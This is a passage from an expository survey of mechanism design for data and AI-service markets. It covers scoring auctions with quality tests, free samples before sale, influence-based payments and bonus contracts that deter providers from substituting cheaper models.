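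The price markup covers this remaining risk by keeping the provider from winning orders that would pay too little. It doesn't increase what the winner receives, which depends on the runner-up. Suppose A fails 5 percent of the time when it is honest, and a fourth provider has a score of 1.25. A then needs a 1.20/1.25 = 96 percent chance of passing to break even, but its chance is only 95 percent, so it would expect a small loss from winning. If it raises its price from 0.12 to 0.12/0.95 = 0.126, its score becomes 1.26, so it avoids that loss by not winning the auction.

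The proof compares what the provider earns from each report with what it would earn if the buyer knew its noise. A provider that understates its noise by more than τ passes with a probability of at most λ, so it expects a loss on large orders. If it understates by less than τ, it saves the cost of only a few samples. The recommended report earns nearly as much as the provider would if its noise were known, because the buffer and the markup are both small. The best report therefore can't earn much more than the recommended one.

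When large errors in the estimate are as rare as they are for the sample variance of normal data, τ, λ and ε are all of order

√(log N / N).

Ignoring constant factors, this is 0.21 for N = 100 and 0.03 for N = 10,000. N grows only with √β, so the buyer would have to value accuracy 10,000 times as much to reduce it from 0.21 to 0.03.

The division by √β matters when interpreting ε. The payment, √(β·s₂), also grows in proportion to √β, so the possible gain from misreporting shrinks relative to the size of the contract. In money, however, the bound on the gain grows roughly as √(N log N), so a provider might earn more from a slight misreport on a large order than on a small one.

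If every provider uses the recommended report, none can gain more than ε by changing only its own. Economists call this an approximate equilibrium. Other equilibria may exist, and Hu and colleagues do not show that providers will settle on this one.

They also compare the buyer's loss in this equilibrium, L, with its loss if it knew everything and could pay the best provider exactly its cost. If s₁ and s₂ are the two lowest honest scores, that ideal loss is L₁ = 2√(β·s₁), and

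(L − L₁)/L₁ ≤ √(s₂/s₁) − 1 + a term of order (τ + λ).

The buyer pays the part that depends on s₁ and s₂ because it doesn't know the providers' costs, and would pay it even if it could see their quality. In the example, this part is √(1.50/1.20) − 1, or 11.8 percent. The last term comes from noise in the test and shrinks toward zero as orders grow. If the buyer throws away data that fail the test and buys elsewhere, the result still holds on average, because failures are rare.

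### What the simulations found

The theorem doesn't show how large an order has to be in practice, so Hu and colleagues also computed providers' best reports in two simulated markets. In both, they varied the quality that one provider reported, while that provider bid its true cost and the other nine reported honestly.

In the labelling market based on CIFAR-10H, each provider reports m, the number of independent labels it supplies per image. The noise of one labelled image is

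v = (variation between images) + (disagreement between people)/m,

so extra labels reduce only the second part. The buyer can't observe m directly, but it can estimate m from how much the delivered results vary. It uses 200 reference images to convert any value of m into a value of v.

Hu and colleagues tried a strict test, which compared the claim with the buyer's best estimate of m, and a lenient one, which compared it with the 95 percent upper confidence bound on m. They used an upper bound because a higher m means better data. They set β to 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000.

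Either test brought the provider's best claim much closer to the truth, and raising β brought it closer still. The provider claimed considerably fewer labels than it supplied under the strict test, but only slightly fewer under the lenient one. At β = 1,000,000, the lenient test also made taking part worthwhile for many more combinations of cost and quality.

The other market is closer to the example of A, B and C. The data follow a normal distribution, costs range from 0.1 to 0.2 per sample, and noise ranges from 10 to 20. With β at 10, 100 and 1000, the smallest possible orders are about 15, 50 and 158 samples. Here the strict test uses the plain sample variance, and the lenient one uses the lower confidence bound with a 5 percent failure rate.

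At moderate values of β, the strict test again led providers, especially those with noisier data, to understate their quality. But the lenient test led them to exaggerate it slightly, the opposite of its effect in the CIFAR-10H market. A buyer therefore can't assume that the remaining errors will be understatements. In both markets, the best claim approached the truth faster under the lenient test.

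These simulations show what a provider would do if it correctly calculated its best report and its rivals were honest. The simulated CIFAR-10H market used real images and human labels, but a computer generated the providers' deliveries from them.

### Quality as one number that the provider knows

The contract treats quality as one number, which is also why it is best to buy everything from a single provider. But a buyer who wants to estimate several things may need two providers, such as one with good data on children and another with good data on adults, and that difference can't be captured in a single score.

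The provider also has to know this number. A clinic may know how much its blood pressure readings scatter, but a labelling company can hardly know how informative its labels will be about a classifier it has never seen. In the CIFAR-10H simulation, Hu and colleagues therefore ask the provider for the number of independent labels and leave the conversion to the buyer. Where no conversion exists, they suggest that the provider supply a pilot dataset instead of a number. The buyer could then test whether the full delivery resembles the pilot.

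Their contract also gives a provider no reason to exceed its claim, because the buyer pays the same for data that barely pass the test as for much better data. This does no harm in their model, where quality is fixed. But after winning the order, the provider of a language model can choose how much computation to use for each answer.

### Paying for the measured quality of a model service

In the auction of Artola Velasco and colleagues, the payment rises and falls with quality, because the winner receives the value of its quality minus the largest difference between value and price among the losing bidders.

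The table shows both providers in their example, where each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the buyer.

| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Value to the buyer | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low computation | 70% | $1.40 | $0.25 | $1.15 |
| Provider 1, high computation | 90% | $1.80 | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Provider 2, low computation | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
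| Provider 2, high computation | 95% | $1.90 | $10.00 | −$8.10 |

If both providers bid honestly, provider 1 wins with its low mode, receives $0.90 and makes a profit of $0.65. But if the platform running the auction accepts the quality reports without checking them, provider 1 could claim 90 percent accuracy, run the low mode anyway and receive $1.30. Its profit would rise to $1.05, and the buyer's net value would fall from $0.50 to $0.10.

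Artola Velasco and colleagues therefore add a verification stage. The winner answers the buyer's queries, and the platform grades a random sample of the answers. It then pays

the value of the measured quality − the best losing difference.

The claimed quality still helps decide who wins, but it no longer affects the payment. Provider 1 receives $0.90 on average for its low mode, whatever it claims. If it actually ran the high mode, it would receive $1.30 but keep only $0.30 after the cost of $1.00. Suppose provider 2 claims 95 percent accuracy at a price of $0.50 and beats provider 1. Provider 2's measured quality is worth $1.00 and the best losing difference is $1.15, so it owes the platform $0.15. It has also spent $0.50 on the answers, so it loses $0.65 in total.

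The paper proves that honesty is a dominant strategy in this auction. If the platform's estimate of quality is right on average, a winner's expected profit is its true value minus its cost, minus the largest difference between value and cost among the losing bids. Once it has won, this profit doesn't depend on the quality or price it bid, so it does best to choose the mode with the largest gap between value and cost. If it bids that mode's quality and cost, it wins exactly when its expected profit would be positive.

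The test can be very noisy without changing this result. Suppose the platform grades a single answer and values it at $2 if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong. Provider 1 then receives $1.50 with a probability of 0.7 and pays $0.50 with a probability of 0.3, so on average it still receives $0.90. Errors in either direction cancel out here, whereas the contract for data needs a fairly precise estimate because the provider loses its entire payment if the estimate crosses a threshold.

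However, providers have to bear this risk, and the platform has to be able to collect money from them. If it could only withhold payment and graded a single answer, provider 2 would receive 85 cents half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 42.5 cents instead of minus 15. That nearly covers its cost of 50 cents, and a provider with slightly lower costs could profit by lying. Grading more answers would make such lucky results rarer.

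The theorem also doesn't make the quality reports reliable. Only the difference between the claimed value and the price affects who wins, so Provider 1 could claim 80 percent accuracy instead of 70 and raise its price by 20 cents without changing the outcome. A provider gains nothing from a false report under this contract but may lose nothing either, so the buyer shouldn't use the reports for other purposes.

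Artola Velasco and colleagues compared their auction with a simulated version of the present market, using school mathematics problems. With nine providers whose models could generate several answers to each problem and pick the best, the auction reduced the number of answers per problem from 16 to 2, increased the buyers' net value by 29 percent and cut the providers' profit by 28 percent. With three providers of reasoning models, the buyers gained only 2.8 percent and the providers' profit tripled, because the winner had a larger lead over its rivals. These figures depend on the paper's assumptions that providers charge 25 percent more than their costs and that a percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.8 cents.

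The auction requires an agreed measure of quality, which is easier to find for mathematics or programming than for open-ended writing. Providers could also collude, as in Vickrey's auction. In *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, Cao, Wang and colleagues apply mechanism design to two further kinds of cheating, in which providers secretly substitute a cheaper model or pad their answers to increase the bill.

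### Testing over many purchases

A buyer with thousands of similar queries can do without quality reports. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a platform where providers bid only on cost, and the platform finds out their quality by grading every answer. The user sets a minimum quality, and the platform looks for the cheapest provider that meets it.

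Like the lenient test for data, the platform gives providers the benefit of the doubt. It excludes a provider only if the provider's average grade plus a safety margin falls below the minimum. After m graded answers from a provider, the margin is

√( ln(2π²Km²/(3δ)) / (2m) ),

where K is the number of providers and δ is the accepted risk of ever excluding one that is good enough. With four providers and δ = 0.05, the margin is 28 percentage points after 100 answers and 3.5 points after 10,000.

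The platform sends most queries to the provider with the lowest bid, after an adjustment that favours providers it has tried less often. The payment depends on the rivals' bids, as in a second-price auction. Providers may not know what a new kind of query will cost them, so they bid their average cost so far. Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that this bid gives a provider the best guaranteed result when the provider knows neither its rivals nor how many queries remain.

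In simulations with 70,000 queries, the platform eventually sent at least 96 percent of them to the cheapest provider that was good enough. It was slow to rule out a provider that was only slightly too weak. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one provider's accuracy was 3.7 percentage points below the minimum, and the platform needed about 11,000 queries to exclude it. The number of queries needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so half the gap would take about four times as many.

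Users pay for this learning, because the platform pays the maximum price whenever it tries a provider just to gather information. Near the end of the run, users still paid 10 percent less than the listed price on the science questions, where two good providers had similar costs. On school mathematics they paid 51 percent more than the listed price, because the cheapest good provider had a large cost advantage and kept the difference under the second-price rule.

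Rontogiannis and colleagues assume that each provider's quality stays the same. If it doesn't, a long record of good answers can hide a decline. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 75 percent, and one of four providers averages 80 percent over 10,000 answers, then switches to a cheaper model with 60 percent accuracy. By the formula above, the provider could answer about 6,400 more queries before the platform excluded it.

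## Asking for free samples before the sale

A buyer can also ask each provider to include a few samples with its bid, and use them to estimate the noise before choosing a provider. This removes the need for quality reports, which might be false. An honest provider also no longer risks losing the cost of a whole order because of one unlucky test after delivery.

Free samples are by far the most widely used way to show buyers a data product in advance, according to *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (2022), which covers 180 entities that trade data online. Some marketplaces instead offer a sandbox, where a buyer can work with the real data but can't copy it. But the samples may be poor evidence. In *Try Before You Buy*, Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris (2020) looked at more than 75 marketplaces and found that almost all of them gave buyers only a description, a price and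 sometimes an outdated sample. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask when providers would choose to give away as much evidence as they can.

### How the samples change the buyer's belief

In the model, K providers compete. For a given buyer, a provider's data is either precise, with noise v_L, or noisy, with noise v_H. Everyone knows the probability μ that the data is precise and the range from which costs come.

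1. Before a buyer arrives, each provider commits to giving away m samples, up to a maximum of M. It can choose zero but not one, because a single sample has no variance.
2. A buyer arrives, and each provider learns its own cost and noise for that buyer's question.
3. Each provider reports a cost, which may be false, and hands over its free samples.
4. The buyer computes the variance of each provider's free samples, S², and updates its belief about that provider.
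5. The buyer chooses a provider, orders more samples and pays for them.

Because the commitment comes first, a refusal to give samples tells the buyer nothing about quality.

The update in step 4 follows Bayes' rule. Let Λ be the number of times likelier the observed S² is if the data is precise than if it is noisy. The probability that the data is noisy is then

P = 1 / (1 + Λ·μ/(1 − μ)),

and for normally distributed data,

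Λ = (v_H/v_L)^((m−1)/2) × exp(−(m−1) × S² × (1/v_L − 1/v_H)/2).

The buyer's new estimate of the noise is the average of the two levels, weighted by their probabilities:

v̄ = v_L + P × (v_H − v_L).

Suppose v_L = 10, v_H = 20 and μ = 0.5, so v̄ is 15 before the buyer sees any samples. If a provider gives 11 samples, v̄ falls when S² is below 13.9 and rises when it is above. Eleven samples are fairly weak evidence. About 18 percent of precise providers would look worse than if they had given none, and about 27 percent of noisy ones would look better.

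### Virtual cost

The buyer still doesn't know the providers' costs. Suppose 100 providers have one sample each, with costs spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.20. If the buyer offers 0.15, the 50 cheapest accept and it pays 7.50. If it offers 0.16, 60 accept and it pays 9.60. The ten additional samples cost their providers about 0.155 each, but the buyer's bill rises by 2.10, or 0.21 per additional sample, because it also has to pay the first 50 providers more.

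This 0.21 is the virtual cost of a provider whose true cost is 0.155. It consists of the provider's own cost plus the extra profit that the buyer must leave to cheaper providers, who could otherwise gain by claiming to be expensive. The general formula is

ψ(c) = c + F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the probability that a provider's cost is at most c, and f(c) is the density of costs at c. For costs uniform on [0.1, 0.2], F(c) = 10(c − 0.1) and f(c) = 10, so

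ψ(c) = c + (c − 0.1) = 2c − 0.1.

A provider with a cost of 0.10 has a virtual cost of 0.10, but one with a cost of 0.20 has a virtual cost of 0.30. The buyer therefore treats the second provider as three times as expensive as the first, when it is only twice as expensive. This hurts providers whose data is better but costs more to produce. Che's buyer similarly gains by giving quality less weight than it deserves.

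Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the buyer should order everything from the provider with the lowest v̄ × ψ(c). If β is again the buyer's weight on accuracy, the best order is

n = √(βv̄/ψ(c)),

which they write as σ̄/√(λψ), with σ̄ = √v̄ and λ = 1/β. This is the quantity formula from the scoring auction, with expected noise in place of known noise and virtual cost in place of price. Since the buyer can't order a fraction of a sample, it rounds n down, which increases its loss by at most a factor of 1/(n − 1). The result requires virtual cost to rise with true cost, as it does here.

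Consider two new providers, D and E, and a buyer with β = 1000. Each provider gives 11 free samples.

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per sample (c) | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Virtual cost (ψ) | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| v̄ × ψ without free samples | 2.70 | 2.10 |
| Variance of the free samples (S²) | 8 | 18 |
| Expected noise (v̄) | 11.9 | 17.4 |
| v̄ × ψ with free samples | 2.14 | 2.43 |

Without the samples, E would win because it is cheaper. With them, D wins and sells √(1000 × 11.9/0.18), or about 256 samples.

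To keep D honest about its cost, the buyer has to pay it more than that cost. D would still have won with any reported cost up to c* = 0.152, and one payment that works is

c × n(c) + the integral of n from c to c*,

where n(c) is the order that D would get by reporting c. The integral is D's profit, about 3.1. If D claimed a cost of 0.15 instead, the buyer would pay more per sample but order only 243, and D would earn slightly less.

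### Why providers may give nothing away

In the model, free samples cost nothing to produce, so a provider would withhold them only because of what they might reveal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that for any number of providers, there are noise levels and prior beliefs at which giving no samples is an equilibrium. This equilibrium arises when noisy data is far worse than precise data.

Suppose 90 percent of providers have precise data with v = 10 and the rest have noisy data with v = 1000, so the average v is 109. Costs are still uniform on [0.1, 0.2], and β is 1000. We assume for simplicity that free samples would reveal a provider's noise exactly.

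If no provider gives free samples, the buyer has to order a lot in case the data is very noisy. It would order 738 samples from a provider whose cost is 0.15, but would need only 223 if that provider proved its data was precise. Proving quality therefore helps a provider win the order but also makes the order smaller.

If the free samples show that the provider's data is noisy, the provider can never win. Its expected noise would be nine times that of its rivals, but its virtual cost can't be less than a third of theirs.

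With two providers, one that gives no samples expects to earn 12.6, while one that switches to giving them expects 9.5, so neither wants to go first. With three providers, the expected profit from giving no samples falls to 6.6 because each provider wins less often. The expected profit from giving samples stays at 9.5 because a provider known to be precise beats any number of unproven rivals. If noisy data had v = 2500 instead of 1000, however, giving no samples would be more profitable even with three providers.

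*Data Evaluation*, an article in *Management Science*, finds a similar reluctance in a market where the seller knows how good its data is and later competes with the buyer to sell products. A seller with valuable data has to give free samples to distinguish itself from one with poor data. The samples increase the amount of data sold and its price, but reduce the better seller's profit. In some cases, both kinds of seller would rather keep the buyer uncertain.

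### Why competition brings the samples out

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, if the noise levels and beliefs stay fixed, giving the maximum, M, becomes the only equilibrium once there are enough providers.

The proof relies on a limit to how good a provider can look with few samples. Even if its free samples happened to be identical, so that S² = 0, the buyer's estimate of its noise could not fall below

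v_L + (v_H − v_L) / (1 + (μ/(1 − μ)) × (v_H/v_L)^((m−1)/2)).

With noise levels of 10 and 20 and μ = 0.5, this limit is 14.1 for two free samples, 12 for five and 10.3 for eleven. When many rivals give the maximum, one of them is likely to have both excellent samples and a cost near the bottom of the range. A provider that gave fewer samples can't beat that rival, however low its own cost is. The provider's chance of winning therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of rivals giving the maximum grows, whereas the profit from giving the maximum shrinks only polynomially.

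The theorem doesn't specify how many providers are enough, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated markets with two to ten providers who could each give up to five samples. The standard deviation of noisy data was between 2 and 300 times that of precise data. With ten providers, giving all five samples was the only equilibrium they found, whatever the ratio. With fewer providers, the same was true at low ratios, but giving nothing was an equilibrium at high ones.

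In between, for every number of providers from two to nine, they found at least one ratio with an equilibrium in which every provider gives two samples. With five providers and ratios from 140 to 250, there were two equilibria, one with no free samples and one with two from each provider, so two markets with the same costs and data could differ in how much buyers learn. For some settings, they found no equilibrium in which all providers give the same number. One may still exist, because the method can miss an equilibrium when the alternatives are almost as profitable.

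The cases with five providers and no free samples are rather extreme. A ratio of 140 in standard deviations means noisy data has almost 20,000 times the variance of precise data. At the simulation's settings, a provider known to have precise data would then sell only two to six samples. With two or three providers, as in the example above, much smaller differences can be enough for providers to offer no free samples. A buyer with few bidders might therefore do better to make free samples a condition of bidding than to wait for providers to offer them.

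### Are the free samples like the rest?

The buyer can learn from free samples only if, as the model assumes, they resemble the data it will receive. Suppose a provider with v = 20 takes 22 readings and gives away the 11 closest to the middle. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the variance of those 11 will be about 3. In the example with noise levels of 10 and 20, the buyer would estimate the noise at 10.6. An honest provider with v = 10 and a typical sample variance of 10 would get an estimate of 12.8, so the cheat would look more precise than the honest provider. This auction doesn't punish the cheat, because its payment doesn't depend on the data it delivers.

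The buyer could ask to choose the free samples at random, but this works only for data that already exists. The buyer would still need to test data collected after the order once it is delivered. Random sampling also doesn't protect against fabricated data.

Sample variance also does not measure bias. If a clinic's blood pressure monitor always reads 10 points too high, its readings may scatter very little, and the buyer would mistake the clinic for an excellent provider. This cannot happen in the model, where every provider's samples are assumed to be right on average. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest dropping both assumptions in future work.

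### The provider's fear of free riding

Providers may also worry that the buyer will use the free samples and never buy. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962: a buyer can't judge information without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay once it has seen it.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the buyer uses free samples only to judge quality. They point to evaluation-only licences and controlled environments that limit what a buyer can keep. The assumption matters most in competitive markets, where their model predicts the most samples. If 50 providers each gave 11 samples, the buyer would have 550, more than twice as many as it ordered from D, and might not need to order anything if it could keep them.

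Even a single provider can lose much of its data's value by giving free samples. Suppose a buyer with β = 1000 already has 50 samples with v = 10. Its error is 10/50 = 0.2, which costs it 200. A provider with 150 samples of the same quality could reduce the error to 10/200 = 0.05 and the cost to 50, so its data is worth 150 to the buyer. If the buyer gets 50 of those samples for free and keeps them, its error falls to 0.1 and its cost to 100. The other 100 samples are then worth only 50, so the provider has lost two thirds of its data's value by giving away a third of the samples.

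Drakopoulos and Makhdoumi (2023), in *Providing Data Samples for Free*, confirm that a single seller doesn't profit from giving free samples to a buyer that wants a more precise estimate. They find an exception when the buyer uses the data for a business decision, such as setting a price, and starts with a mistaken estimate. Free samples can then show the buyer that it needs the data more than it thought.

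In *Selling Data To a Machine Learner*, Chen, Li and Xu (2022) consider a buyer who trains a model on a free part of a dataset before the seller sets a price for the rest. Neither side knows beforehand how useful the data will be. If the buyer values every percentage point of accuracy equally, the seller does best to give away no data. A free sample is more likely to pay if a model with low accuracy is worth little to the buyer, since the sample is then of little use without the rest.

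Milchtaich (2026), in *Freemium Model for Information Provision*, proves a more general result for a single seller and a buyer who start with the same beliefs. If the buyer uses the information only to choose its own best action, the seller can't gain by giving some of it away. Any gain for the seller would have to come at the buyer's expense, but knowing more never makes such a buyer worse off.

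When the buyer and seller hold different beliefs, a free sample can work against the buyer. *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* (Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to update a firewall. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing. The manager is 90 percent sure which is right, and so would pay at most 0.10 to know for certain. The seller thinks either choice is equally likely to be right. It offers a free test that will either confirm the manager's view or reduce the manager's confidence to 50 percent, in which case full information is worth 0.50 to the manager. The manager puts the chance of losing confidence at 20 percent and expects to pay 0.10 on average, while the seller puts it at five in nine and expects to receive 0.28. The paper shows that a regulator whose beliefs lie between the two might protect buyers by banning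 free samples.

In all four models, a single seller decides whether giving information away will increase its revenue, and usually it won't. The result that providers give away as much information as they can depends on their having rivals who would otherwise win the order.

### Trying data without taking it

A provider has less reason to withhold data if the buyer can test it without getting a copy. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, Hannun and Van Der Maaten, 2022) proposes using secure multi-party computation for this. Each side splits its data into pieces that look random on their own, and the two sides compute a result from the pieces without revealing the data.

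Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, describe a hypothetical deal in which Amazon wants to find likely camera buyers among its customers and Instagram has a list of users interested in photography. A computation tells Amazon how many people are on both lists, but not who they are. A basic version would protect the data but still let the seller cheat by altering the result or by entering better data than it intends to sell. Peng and colleagues prevent the first with a version that detects departures from the agreed procedure. They address the second with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes, so the buyer can check that the data delivered is the data the seller entered. To save time, the buyer can check the fingerprints of a random selection of the data instead of all of it.

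They also show that such a test can benefit both sides. If both learn what the data is worth before the seller sets a price, the buyer never overpays, and a seller whose data is better than expected can charge more.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, address the same paradox for inventors who need to show an idea to an investor. They propose that AI agents inspect the idea and decide on the payment inside tamper-proof hardware, so that the investor can't take the idea without paying. Because the agents may make mistakes, they also limit what the agents can spend and accept.

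A sandbox is simpler, but both sides have to trust the marketplace that runs it. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris tested how much a buyer gains if the marketplace reports how accurate the buyer's model would be after training on each dataset. They compared this buyer with others who chose by price or by the amount of data, using artificial data and a real task of predicting taxi demand. The buyer who could try the data made more profit, and its advantage was largest when prices were unrelated to how useful the datasets were.

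## Paying for measured results instead of reported quality

Free samples show what a provider's data looked like before the sale, but they don't make the provider careful afterwards. A buyer can instead base payment on how well the delivered data or model performs, without asking for quality reports. The provider then has no quality report to exaggerate and can earn more only by getting better results.

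Performance is hard to measure. A buyer who needs data to estimate something doesn't know the right answer, so it can't simply mark each delivery right or wrong.

### Judging each source against the others

Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2015), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, get around this by using the other sources as a yardstick. Each source supplies one value and can make it less noisy by spending more effort on it. The buyer predicts that value from everyone else's data and pays

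a − b × (the source's value − the prediction)².

Let e be the money that a source spends on effort, and v(e) the noise that results. The source's value misses the truth by an error with variance v(e), and the prediction misses it by an independent error with variance g. The expected squared distance between them is v(e) + g, so the source expects a profit of

a − b × (v(e) + g) − e.

This is highest where −b × dv/de = 1, so the source keeps spending until another dollar of effort saves it only a dollar in deductions. The others' effort affects g but not this condition, so the source has a dominant strategy. To obtain a particular level of effort, the buyer sets b to −1/(dv/de) at that level. The buyer then sets a to e + b × (v(e) + g), so that the expected payment equals the cost of the effort.

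Suppose ten clinics each supply one blood pressure reading, with v(e) = 100/e, and the buyer's weight on accuracy, β, is 100. If each clinic spends e, the remaining error costs the buyer 1000/e and the clinics spend 10e in total. The sum is lowest at e = 10, where v = 10 and dv/de = −1, so b = 1. For the average of the other nine readings, g = 10/9, so a ≈ 21.11. A clinic that spends 10 expects to receive 10. One that spends 5 expects to receive nothing, and one that spends 20 expects to receive 15, so each would lose 5 on average.

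Cai and colleagues prove that the buyer's total cost is as low as it would be if the buyer could dictate each source's effort and reimburse the sources only for that effort. The result holds for linear and polynomial regression, among other methods. To estimate an average, the buyer needs at least two sources, unless it later learns a true value that it can use for comparison.

The buyer never observes effort, but it has to know how much noise each source can remove for a given cost. If one clinic had better equipment, with v(e) = 50/e, it would spend only 7.07 under the contract above and keep a profit of 5.86. A clinic with v(e) = 200/e would lose at least 8.28, so it would refuse the contract.

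A clinic that fits the buyer's assumptions still breaks even only on average. If errors are normally distributed, about one clinic in six ends up owing the buyer money. The clinics' errors must also be independent, since clinics with the same bias would confirm each other's mistakes.

### Paying for the improvement in a model

Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, consider it unrealistic that a buyer would know every source's costs so precisely. They also point out that sources can choose what to report, not only how hard to work. Their buyer needs only an upper limit on the cost of effort. It pays for each data point's influence, which is

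(test loss without the point) − (test loss with the point).

The test loss is the model's average error on separate test data. If adding a data point reduces the test loss from 0.50 to 0.48, the point's influence is 0.02. The buyer pays the provider this influence multiplied by a rate high enough to cover the provider's effort.

If the other sources are honest and a source believes its own errors average out to zero, it maximises its expected influence by reporting what it observed. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, though not a dominant strategy.

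To see what happens when some sources make up their data, let h be the share of honest reports among n. Let D be the mean squared difference between the predictions of a model trained only on honest data and one trained only on invented data. Richardson and colleagues derive the approximate influence of one more report:

- 2D(1 − h)²/n if it is honest;
- −2Dh(1 − h)/n if it is invented.

At h = 0.8, a provider loses four times as much from an invented report as it earns from an honest one. But as h approaches 1, the influence of an honest report approaches zero in this approximation. A buyer with reliable sources must therefore pay a very high rate for very small improvements.

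These formulas assume that the buyer has its own test data. If it takes the test data from the reports instead, honest reports earn more than invented ones only if

h > 1/2 + (error of honest data − error of invented data)/(2D).

Suppose the true average blood pressure is 125 and the cheats always report 120, so the squared gap D is 25. The honest readings have a variance v of 10, while the invented ones don't vary. Honesty then pays better only if more than 70 percent of the reports are honest. Even independent test data can mislead the buyer if a source knows it. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes that such a source can raise its reward by discarding data that doesn't match the test data.

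Influence also depends on timing. If the buyer starts with 100 artificial data points, a source that arrives after 100 others earns about an eighth as much as the first. Richardson and colleagues welcome this because it encourages sources to deliver early. Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs (2025), in *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*, point out that people whose data adds almost nothing would receive nothing, even though someone had to collect that data. A provider may also gain by submitting its data under several names. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) shows that this can happen even under the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a reward fairly by contribution.

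Retraining a model for every data point is slow, so Richardson and colleagues developed an approximation. The usual approximation makes the average influence zero, which makes it useless for payments. Their version reduced the relative error from 1.6 percent to 0.01 percent on a red wine dataset, and from 16 percent to 0.3 percent on a crime dataset. These experiments tested the calculation, but not whether people respond to the payments as the theory predicts.

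### Buying a model without seeing its data

A provider may also collect the data and train the model itself, so that the buyer can't tell how many samples it used. Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, consider a buyer who sees only the model's accuracy on test examples that it has kept secret. They assume that a model trained on n samples has an expected accuracy of

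1 − θ − d/nᵏ,

where θ is the error that no amount of data can remove, d reflects the complexity of the training method, and k is the speed at which more data helps.

The buyer announces that it will pay a share α of what the measured accuracy is worth to it. If perfect accuracy is worth V and a sample costs the provider c, the provider expects a profit of

αV(1 − θ − d/nᵏ) − cn,

which is highest at n = (αkdV/c)^(1/(k+1)). A larger share buys more data but leaves the buyer less of the value.

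Ananthakrishnan and colleagues recommend a share of 1/(k+1)^((k+1)/k). The share is 25 percent if k = 1, about 30 percent if k = 1/2, and never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent. They prove that this share gets the buyer at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what it would get if it knew everything and paid the provider only its costs. If samples are cheap enough and θ is not too high, the buyer can calculate the share without knowing c, d or θ.

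With V = 10,000, c = 10, d = 10, k = 1 and θ = 0.05, the provider would ideally collect 100 samples at a cost of 1,000 and reach 85 percent accuracy, leaving the buyer with 7,500. If the provider gets a 25 percent share, it collects 50 samples and reaches 75 percent accuracy. It receives 1,875 and the buyer keeps 5,625, three quarters of the ideal amount. A buyer who knew all the numbers would offer about 15.5 percent and keep about 5,880, so not knowing them costs the buyer little in this case.

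The guarantee holds even if the buyer has only one test example. The buyer would pay 2,500 if the model got that example right and nothing otherwise, which still averages 1,875. But the provider would spend 500 on data and have a one-in-four chance of receiving nothing.

With more test examples, the buyer can offer several combinations of accuracy and payment instead of a fixed share. But only the provider knows θ, so it can then pretend that an easy task is hard. To prevent this, the buyer has to leave the provider some profit on easy tasks and accept fewer samples on hard ones.

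### The smallest bonus that pays for a better model

Buyers of model services usually pay by the token (a word or piece of a word) or by subscription. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that neither gives the provider a reason to run the stronger model. The buyer can make substituting a weaker model unprofitable instead of trying to detect it.

Suppose a better model costs the provider c_H per task and succeeds with probability q_H, while a cheaper one costs c_L and succeeds with probability q_L. The buyer pays a bonus b for each success and nothing for a failure. The provider earns at least as much with the better model if

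q_H × b − c_H ≥ q_L × b − c_L, so b ≥ (c_H − c_L)/(q_H − q_L).

The bonus must also cover the better model's cost, so b has to be at least c_H/q_H.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) takes success rates and costs for several Claude models from a public leaderboard of 50 software tasks. It uses the price users pay for access as a stand-in for the provider's own costs. The table applies the two formulas to two pairs of models.

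| | Opus 4.1 instead of Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4.5 High instead of Sonnet 3.7 High |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 61% and 50% | 72% and 54% |
| Cost per task | $27.03 and $8.05 | $9.28 and $7.78 |
| Bonus that deters the cheaper model | $172.55 | $8.33 |
| Bonus that covers the better model's cost | $44.31 | $12.89 |
| Average payment at the larger bonus | $105.25 | $9.28 |
| Provider's average profit | $78.22 | $0 |

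In the first pair, the better model costs over three times as much but succeeds only 1.22 times as often. The buyer has to pay $105.25 on average for a service that costs $27.03 to provide, because the provider could otherwise save money by running Sonnet 3.7 and still collect the bonus half the time. A buyer who could see which model was running would want Opus whenever a solved task was worth more than $173, but one who can't should settle for Sonnet 3.7 unless a solved task is worth at least $884. In the second pair, the success rate rises by a larger factor than the cost, so a bonus that covers the cost is enough.

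If the buyer could fine the provider $78.22 for each failure and pay $94.33 for each success, it would pay only $27.03 on average for Opus. Limited liability rules out such fines, but the buyer can still reduce its average payment by judging several tasks together. If it pays $1,784 only if all five tasks in a group succeed, a provider that has to use one model for all five will choose Opus. The average payment falls to about $30 per task, but the provider goes unpaid 92 percent of the time.

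### Deciding when to inspect

These examples assume that the buyer can recognise a success for free. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer with two tests, one cheap and rough, the other more informative but costly. Before the provider chooses a model, the buyer announces which results of the rough test will lead it to run the costly one. It also announces what it will pay for each rough result if it runs only the rough test, and for each combination of results if it runs both.

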